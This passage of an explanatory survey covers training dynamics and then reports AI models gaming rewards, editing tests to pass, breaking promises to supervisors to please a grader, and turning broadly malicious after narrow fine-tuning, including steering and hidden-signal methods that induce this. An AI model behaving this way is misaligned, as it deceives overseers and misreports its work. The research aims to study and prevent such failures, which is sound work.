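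Even a mature learning mechanics would leave out much of what people want explained. Simon and colleagues consider it all but hopeless to track individual parameters in practical systems. They expect the theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, and say it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. For example, it might predict a chatbot's loss to three decimal places without explaining why the chatbot refuses a particular request. Simon and colleagues think the theory could still help researchers who study internal mechanisms by explaining how those mechanisms form.

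### Counting the directions that matter

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt to connect the course of training with a model's internal structure. It starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights can give the same loss, and it measures how much the weights can change around a solution while the loss stays nearly the same.

The weights near a solution that have loss within ε of the minimum form a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. It is a different quantity from the curvature written as λ in the last section.

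Suppose there is one weight, w, and the loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. For ε = 0.0001, the ranges are 0.02 and 0.2 long. The second is ten times longer because w⁴ is much flatter near its minimum. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes zero to λ.

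When the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be much smaller. The earlier model f(x) = uvx has two weights, but they can move along the curve of solutions uv = 3 without raising the loss, so λ at any solution is ½ instead of 1. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is half as far above the minimum.

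The coefficient matters because of a result in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not pick one set of weights but gives every set a probability, based on how well it fits the data. With n training examples, the learner favours the region with the smallest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the region's best point and some smaller terms are left out. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.0001 lower than solution B, but its λ is higher by 5. With 100,000 examples, A gains 10 from its lower loss and loses about 58 from its higher λ, so the learner strongly prefers B. With a million examples, A gains 100 and loses 69, and the preference reverses. The switch comes at about 670,000 examples. This is how the theory accounts for sudden stages in learning: a simple solution dominates until there is enough evidence to justify a more complicated one.

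But gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner. It follows a single path through the weights, and its stages appear as the number of steps grows, not necessarily the amount of data. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the correspondence between gradient descent and Bayesian learning is still a hypothesis, with some theoretical and experimental support. The formula also leaves out the learning rate and the optimiser, and both can change which solution training finds.

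### Estimating the coefficient during training

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead start from the trained weights w\* and take many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards w\*. The weights wander around the low-loss region. The estimate of λ is

nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w\*)

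where a larger β keeps the weights closer to the minimum. The formula gives the right answer in the simple cases. If we ignore the pull towards w\*, a loss of w² averages 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½. A loss of w⁴ averages 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼.

Researchers can repeat this at successive checkpoints to see when a model's solution becomes more or less tightly constrained. Hoogland and colleagues used such changes to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. The third and fourth stages coincided with the formation of the model's induction circuit, which helps it continue repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared before, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" the next time the model reads "the". One attention head looks up the previous occurrence, and another copies what came next.

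The estimates are harder to trust for larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. Under standard settings, the wandering moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer measured the solution that training had found. When they strengthened the pull back towards the trained weights enough to keep the predictions intact, the estimate reflected only the pull.

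To address this, they disturbed one attention head or MLP layer at a time, within a region where the predictions stayed the same. They measured all 144 components at 154 checkpoints while the model learned to close nested brackets. Separately, they identified the circuit for this task by removing or replacing parts of the model. Components whose removal came to matter more also tended to become more tightly constrained. The median correlation between changes in these two measures from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51.

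This moderately supports the theory, since the two measurements were made independently. But most of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so a rise in one head's figure reveals less about that head than it seems to. The correlation also came from the total curvature of the loss, a much older measure than λ. A count of tightly constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed. The task is also narrow, and Pythia-1B predicted closing brackets correctly only 59.5 per cent of the time with four types of bracket, even at the end of training.

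### Mapping a language model as it develops

The coefficient λ can show when something changes in a model, but not what the model has learned. Susceptibilities add that information by comparing the effects of the same small disturbances on different pieces of text.

To measure a susceptibility, a researcher disturbs the weights of a single attention head, keeps the rest of the model fixed, and records the change in the model's overall loss and in its loss on one token. If the disturbances that raise the overall loss raise the loss on this token even more, the head probably helps to predict the token, and the susceptibility is negative. If they tend to make the token more likely, the head was probably making it less likely, and the susceptibility is positive. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the change in overall loss and the token's loss relative to the average.

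*Embryology of a Language Model* applies this to the same small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLP layers. Each token, taken together with its context, therefore gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers plotted these with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions while keeping near neighbours together as far as possible.

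The resulting map is long and thin because the heads mostly respond together. A single direction accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end of training. At step 900, different kinds of token are mixed along the map's length. Later they separate into bands, with word endings along one side and repeated text along the other. The map also widens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit forms. Over that period, the share of variation in repeated text that lies across the map's width rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

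The researchers already knew about the induction circuit, so its appearance was a check on the method. They also found a structure they had not been looking for, a group of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces and had split off from the main body of the map by step 9,000. By the end of training, these tokens formed a "spacing fin", ordered roughly by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the model learned to count spaces. The researchers could not say how it does so, and no small group of heads is obviously responsible.

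UMAP can distort distances, so the exact shape of the map means little. The spacing fin may also be prominent because the way the researchers split text into tokens made separate spaces very common. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) partly answers the main open question, which was whether the method would work on larger models. It groups tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and finds that tokens from the same group are also close together in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But when the researchers looked for groups in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358, compared with 510 in the small one. Larger models presumably respond to at least as many patterns, so the method is probably missing some. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder with more weights and that distances become noisier.

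### Which inputs a model treats alike

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compare inputs directly, without dividing the model into heads. They disturb all of the model's weights, staying within the low-loss region, and record the loss on each input. The loss kernel is the covariance between the losses on each pair of inputs. If the same disturbances raise the loss on two inputs, the model probably relies on some of the same weights for both.

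The team first tested the method on a small transformer trained to do addition and division modulo 97, where results wrap around to 0 after 96. The two tasks used separate symbols to encourage the model to learn separate mechanisms. If two mechanisms share no weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. Across 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map of the kernel showed one cluster for each task and a small third one for division problems starting with zero, where the answer is always zero. The team did not work out how the model does the arithmetic, so they could not confirm that its mechanisms are separate.

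They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. On a map of 10,000 images, animals and objects formed two large regions with fruit and vegetables between them, and dogs, primates and birds each had their own area. This broadly matched WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels. Some of the match may come from the classifier's outputs, since a disturbance that makes it confuse two breeds of dog will raise its loss on both. The closest pairs of images also often shared a colour, texture or layout.

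The map had no clear structure before training. Animals separated from objects first, then groups such as dogs appeared, and finer distinctions came last. A possible reason, based on the linear network, is that a broad distinction affects many images and so makes a strong pattern in the data. Nobody has shown that this is why Inception-v1 develops in that order.

Adam and colleagues recommend the kernel for generating hypotheses, because it reveals correlations between losses but not their causes. The results also depend on how strongly the sampling pulls the weights back toward their trained values. Computing the kernel for an ImageNet classifier that is tiny by today's standards took three hours on four high-end graphics processors.

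### Using the measurements to choose training data

The strongest test of an explanation of training is whether someone can use it to change the outcome deliberately. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities for this. A susceptibility predicts how a measurement of the model would change if the training data contained slightly more of a given example. Given these predictions for many components and examples, a researcher can choose a change in the model and calculate the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

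They began with the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained normally had one or two induction heads, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. The results matched the prediction, though one might have guessed anyway that a model would not learn to continue repeated text if training ignored its mistakes on such text.

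The second experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. Transformers were trained to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Testing it on the left-out strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

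Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They found strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". Both rules reject these strings, so adding more of them gives neither rule an advantage in accuracy. But λ rose substantially for models that check nesting and hardly changed for models that count, which should make counting more likely. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 models on the original data and 100 on data with more of these strings. Accuracy on the left-out strings averaged 31 per cent in the first group and 0.4 per cent in the second, where all 100 models learned to count. A developer choosing examples by intuition might have added nearly nested strings like these to teach nesting.

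The attempt to push models towards nesting was less successful. The team added strings with nearly equal counts, intending to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both rules, and further for nesting. More models did learn nesting, and average accuracy rose to 50 per cent, but not for the planned reason. The team suggest that the calculation holds for tiny changes to the data and that theirs were too large.

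Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used a similar method on data from physics. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids of varying density to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. Most individual squares do not affect whether a path exists, so the overall loss is a poor measure of whether the model has learned to make paths. The team therefore measured susceptibilities only for squares that had to be filled for a path to exist. The results suggested that the model would learn more about paths from sparser grids, probably because they have fewer alternative routes. When the team retrained the model, it learned faster how to make paths with a larger share of sparse grids and more slowly with a larger share of dense ones.

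In a second model, which predicts the motion of colliding grains, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the model learned to handle collisions. The team did not use that measurement to alter the training.

These experiments show that measurements of a partly or fully trained model can predict the effect of changing its data, at least for small models and simple tasks. Doing the same for a large language model would require reliable sampling in a space of billions of weights, and Ji and colleagues found that the standard method fails at that scale. Even with reliable sampling, reweighting the available examples could not change a measurement that none of them affects.

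## Unintended behaviour from rewards and narrow fine-tuning

When a language model trains with rewards, each update makes everything in a high-scoring reply more likely, including details that didn't contribute to the score. Fine-tuning on examples of one narrow task can have a similar side effect, because the weights it changes also produce the model's replies to everything else.

### How a reward reinforces incidental traits

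Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model that scores its replies for playfulness. The chatbot writes four replies to a question about tax, which score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The best one compares the tax code to a goblin's hoard. A REINFORCE update subtracts the average score, 0.5, and so multiplies the gradient for the best reply by 0.4. That factor applies to every token in the reply, including the joke, the explanation of tax bands, the commas and the word "goblin", because the calculation doesn't identify which words raised the score.

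Over many replies, much of this averages out. Let p = σ(θ) be the probability that a reply mentions a goblin. If such replies earn an average reward of r₁ and the others earn r₀, the overall average is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀, and its slope with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If mentioning goblins makes no difference to the score, the slope is zero and the habit only drifts at random. If replies that mention goblins score slightly higher, training tends to strengthen the habit, whatever the reason for the difference. The reward model may give high scores to the word itself, or goblins may just appear more often in replies that are playful in other ways.

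A rare habit grows slowly at first. With the same difference in reward, the slope is 90 times as steep when goblins appear in 10 per cent of replies as when they appear in 0.1 per cent.

The habit can also spread to contexts where nobody rewarded it, because the same weights produce the replies in both. Suppose a reply mentions goblins with probability p, and the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal a + bn, where n is 1 if the prompt asks for a playful personality and 0 if it doesn't. Let a start at −5 and b at 1, so that goblins appear in 1.8 per cent of playful replies and 0.67 per cent of ordinary ones. The developer trains only on playful replies, where n is always 1, so a and b have the same slope and rise by the same amount. When a and b have each risen by 1, the log-odds for playful replies have risen by 2 and those for ordinary replies by 1. Goblins now appear in 11.9 per cent of playful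 replies and 1.8 per cent of ordinary ones.

Raising b alone by 2 would have had the same effect on playful replies and none on ordinary ones. But that solution fits the training data no better than the others, and gradient descent moves to the nearest one. To keep goblins out of ordinary replies, the developer would have to train on ordinary replies too.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

In late 2025, ChatGPT started mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for playfulness.

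After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This did not seem especially alarming at the time. A few months later, the increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

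This time the staff found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if the model had just picked up an internet fashion.

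The instructions could explain some of the mentions of goblins, but not why they increased from one model to the next. The staff therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs that contained either word.

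This is good evidence about the reward, because comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins appeared more often on easier tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were. It also doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training without that reward and count the mentions of goblins.

Training applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In the model with a and b, this would happen if almost all the change went into a, the part that both kinds of reply share. Something else could in principle have raised both rates together, but OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training.

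Reusing the model's outputs could then make the habit stronger. Developers often take text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use it as demonstrations for later fine-tuning. If that text contains more goblins than usual, the next model learns to imitate them, with no Nerdy prompt or reward involved. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

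OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 fell once users could no longer choose Nerdy. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though users could never choose Nerdy with it. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these words.

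The investigation explains fairly well how the habit developed. A particular reward made it more common, and reused text probably helped it persist. The investigation does not identify which parts of the network now make the model likely to mention goblins. OpenAI was able to act without knowing this because it had the rewards, the training outputs and the fine-tuning data.

### Telling a bad reward from a bad generalisation

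Ten years earlier, OpenAI had trained an agent with a badly chosen reward in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent, trained on those points, found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

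Here the agent did what it was rewarded for. In the best-known case of the opposite failure, the reward was right but the agents learned something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in test levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

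An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. Without the baseline, 59 per cent could easily look like partial success at seeking coins. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

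Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. An agent that got stuck or fell into a pit would instead have failed through lack of skill. The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. One assumes that the agent is maximising some reward function, and the other that it is following a fixed program with no aim. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

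In a related experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The goals "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted its training reward equally well, so the preference for colour must have come from the network, the optimiser or the training images.

You can often tell the two failures apart by calculating the training reward for the unwanted behaviour. The boat scored more by circling than it could have by finishing the course, so its reward was at fault. The CoinRun agent scored 0 when it ran past the coin and could have scored 10 by collecting it, so a faulty reward doesn't explain what it did.

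Retraining gives a second kind of evidence. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it, with no change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. By contrast, more varied races would not have stopped the boat from circling as long as circling earned more reward than finishing.

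By these tests, the goblins had both causes. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures, which was a mistake in the objective. The goblins also spread to ordinary replies, where that reward did not apply, and this was an unexpected generalisation.

The distinction is clear in CoinRun because the rules of the game give a score for every level, including levels the agent never saw. A reward based on people's ratings has no such rules, so if a chatbot behaves badly in a situation that no rater considered, it may not be possible to say what the reward really was there.

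### Goodhart's law

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot eliminate either kind of failure. Even with a perfect objective, a trained model falls short of the best possible one because the network can't represent every function, the training data are finite, and the optimiser stops before it reaches the minimum. The objective is never perfect either, because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula.

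A small gap between the objective and what people want may be harmless at first but become serious as training optimizes the objective further. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

For example, suppose a developer generates some replies and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The true quality of each reply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the reward model usually measures it exactly. But for one reply in a thousand, chosen at random, the score is far too high. These errors vary so much in size that if any are present, the reply with the largest error gets the top score.

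| Number of replies | Average true quality of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 |

Choosing from 100 replies instead of 10 helps, because a set of 100 usually contains no badly overrated replies. A set of 10,000 almost always contains several, so the developer picks one of those and gets a reply of average quality. If the overrated replies also tended to be worse than average, the quality would fall below the average of 5.

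Maier and colleagues describe recent theorems that generalise this. Choosing by score keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the true quality than in the error, but further selection eventually becomes useless or harmful if they are more common in the error.

Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise such systems. The theorems give only limited support for this, because they cover particular families of probability distributions and nobody can measure how the error is distributed without already having a formula for what people want. For the same reason, a developer can't work out the safe limit in advance. In the example above, tests with 10 and 100 replies would have suggested that more replies were better.

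### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a much stranger generalisation than the goblins. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

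*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not occur when the answers contained secure code, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The model saw insecure code in the educational examples too, so the flaws alone don't cause the change. It seems to matter that the assistant in the examples is giving harmful code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

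Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in one of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They gave the resulting models 44 unrelated prompts and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Bad advice in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while good advice in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

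Weakened safety training can't be the whole explanation. The team repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

Rewards can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and misalignment grew as training went on. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a demonstration, which contains hundreds of words from which a model could pick up a malicious tone. They take this as a sign that the model already had some internal representation of misaligned behaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

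Most of these experiments used artificial data in which every answer was bad, and the results were milder in more realistic conditions. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Bad data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model became slightly incoherent. The effect is also easy to reverse. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove it from the model trained on insecure code.

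### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They recorded how active each feature was on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, then picked the 1,000 features that seemed most promising.

A feature may become more active only as a by-product of the change, so the team tested whether these features had any effect. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The researchers added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model was running, a method called steering, and found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

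The reasoning models gave more direct signs of the same thing. Before answering, o3-mini often wrote in its reasoning that it was ChatGPT. After it was trained with rewards for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

On this account, a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes the malicious ones more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since tested it outside OpenAI, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In four open models, they found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters that people use to get round a model's safeguards. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or bring misaligned models almost back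 to normal. Among web pages connected with these features, the team found many stories about villains.

Steering shows that a feature can cause misaligned answers and that removing the feature can prevent them. Steering is weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through that feature alone, since ten different features had similar effects in GPT-4o.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

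The persona account describes a mechanism but does not explain why training uses it. A model could learn to give bad medical advice while its other behaviour stayed the same. Experts whom researchers surveyed before publishing did not predict that the other behaviour would change.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found such a narrow solution by adding a loss term that penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's output probabilities and the original's on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The conference version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

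The model with a and b shows what efficiency could mean here. Suppose n is 1 for medical questions, and the log-odds of bad advice on them must rise by 2. The narrow solution is to raise b alone by 2, a change with a squared length of 4. Raising both a and b by 1 has a squared length of only 2, but it makes bad advice more likely everywhere. Gradient descent makes the smaller change unless something in the loss, such as the penalty, prevents it. A comment on the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* makes a similar point in terms of correlations, saying that a conditional habit requires the model to link its output to its input, while a change of personality doesn't.

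A very small change to a model's weights can be enough to make it broadly misaligned. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports this effect from a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one weight matrix that can only add multiples of one fixed direction to the layer's output. The paper also reports broad misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. They also found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. The result of fine-tuning therefore depends partly on how the model already represents each prompt, which a developer couldn't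 discover by reading the fine-tuning data.

Sometimes a reader would find no sign of the problem in the training data. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. Likewise, filtering out creature words, as OpenAI did, may not fully stop a model from picking up a habit from another model's text.

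### Do trained models pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, disputes the common view that reinforcement learning produces an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather press its own reward button than put the rubbish in the bin.

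Turner argues that the formula for the update gives no reason to expect such an agent. A reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to happen again. If a robot earns rewards for putting away rubbish, training mostly strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even once the robot understands what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at the button.

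Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward as for wanting reward itself. This is his reply to the objection that training should produce agents that want reward, because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. If an agent can earn reward only by reaching a red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people care more about food and friends. The CoinRun agent is another clear example, since it ran straight past its only source of reward.

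The argument is weaker for language models because it depends on what the model is computing when the reward arrives. A robot that starts from random weights has no concept of reward at that point, but a language model has learned about rewards, graders and tests in pre-training. Its reasoning can therefore include thoughts about them from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen those thoughts if they help. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that pre-training would matter in ways the essay had not analysed. Turner also mentions in the essay that a wide range of tasks could favour thoughts about reward over thoughts about rubbish, because thoughts about reward would be useful on every task rather than only one.

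### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that does what its developers want will usually get high scores, so it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is trying to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tackled this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs affect what the model does.

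The team fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented a claim about the grader as fact. Putting the claim in a prompt would not have worked well because the model might have suspected a test. The documents also described another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, as wanting the opposite. Otherwise, if a model started using single quotation marks in code after reading that the grader rewards them, it would be unclear whether it was following the grader's preference or had inferred that users like them too.

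For each pair of parties, the team trained two copies of the model with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy shows some behaviour f, the measure is

R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

A positive result means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a particular party, and tried to identify which was which. The method worked on short programming tasks. On three other tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because it had not learned its role well.

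They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader on matters of style rose during training, though the rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other.

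The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. Almost all of the gap comes from the other copy, which gave up on the task after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A model whose only goal was to complete tasks would not have done that.

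Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This reward hacking need not involve reward-seeking, because a model could learn one trick without any concept of a grader. But the tendency to side with the grader on a point of coding style increased from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the tricks, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

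The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in ways unrelated to the grader. The team checked several other explanations for the rise, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

These results do not refute Turner, who expected trained agents to care about reward to some extent but not mainly. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it tries to please its grader for the sake of something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. None of their tests makes a model choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, which is the choice in Turner's definition. The tests do show that more reinforcement learning made one language model more responsive to what it believed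 its grader wanted, even when its developers wanted something else. Turner's account of how rewards work could explain this. If a model is already thinking about its grader when it earns a reward, training will make it think about its grader more.

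## Tracing behaviour to training examples

OpenAI's staff could trace the goblins partly because they could search for the word "goblin". Most behaviour is harder to search for, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate how much each training example contributed to a given output. They call this training data attribution. For models trained by gradient descent, the calculation can start from an identity that holds for any differentiable loss.

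### How training on one input changes the output for another

Suppose the training steps are so small that the weights move continuously, always in the direction −∇L. The output y(x) for an input x then changes at the rate

dy(x)/dt = −∇y(x) · ∇L

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. The loss L is a sum over training examples, and example i affects it only through the model's output for that example, yᵢ. By the chain rule, ∇L is therefore the sum of ℓᵢ′ ∇yᵢ, where ℓᵢ′ is the slope of the example's loss with respect to its output. This gives

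dy(x)/dt = −Σ ℓᵢ′ (∇y(x) · ∇yᵢ)

Each training example contributes one term. The slope ℓᵢ′ measures how fast the loss on example i rises or falls as the model's output for that example increases, and it is the only part of the term that comes directly from the loss function. The inner product measures how much a change in the weights that moves the output for example i also moves the output for x.

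In the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. The earlier training example has input (1, 2) and target 5. The inner product of (1, 2) with itself is 5, and its inner product with (1, 0) is 1, so training on this example changes the output for (1, 0) a fifth as fast as the output for (1, 2). If the weights start at (3, 0), both outputs start at 3. Training raises the output for (1, 2) by 2, to the target of 5, and the output for (1, 0) by 0.4, to 3.4, which matches the earlier gradient descent result.

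In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler named this inner product the neural tangent kernel for neural networks. (A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are.) In a linear model, the inner product stays the same throughout training. In the model f(x) = uvx, it is (u² + v²)xx′ for inputs x and x′, so it becomes 300 times larger if u and v both grow from 0.1 to √3 during training.

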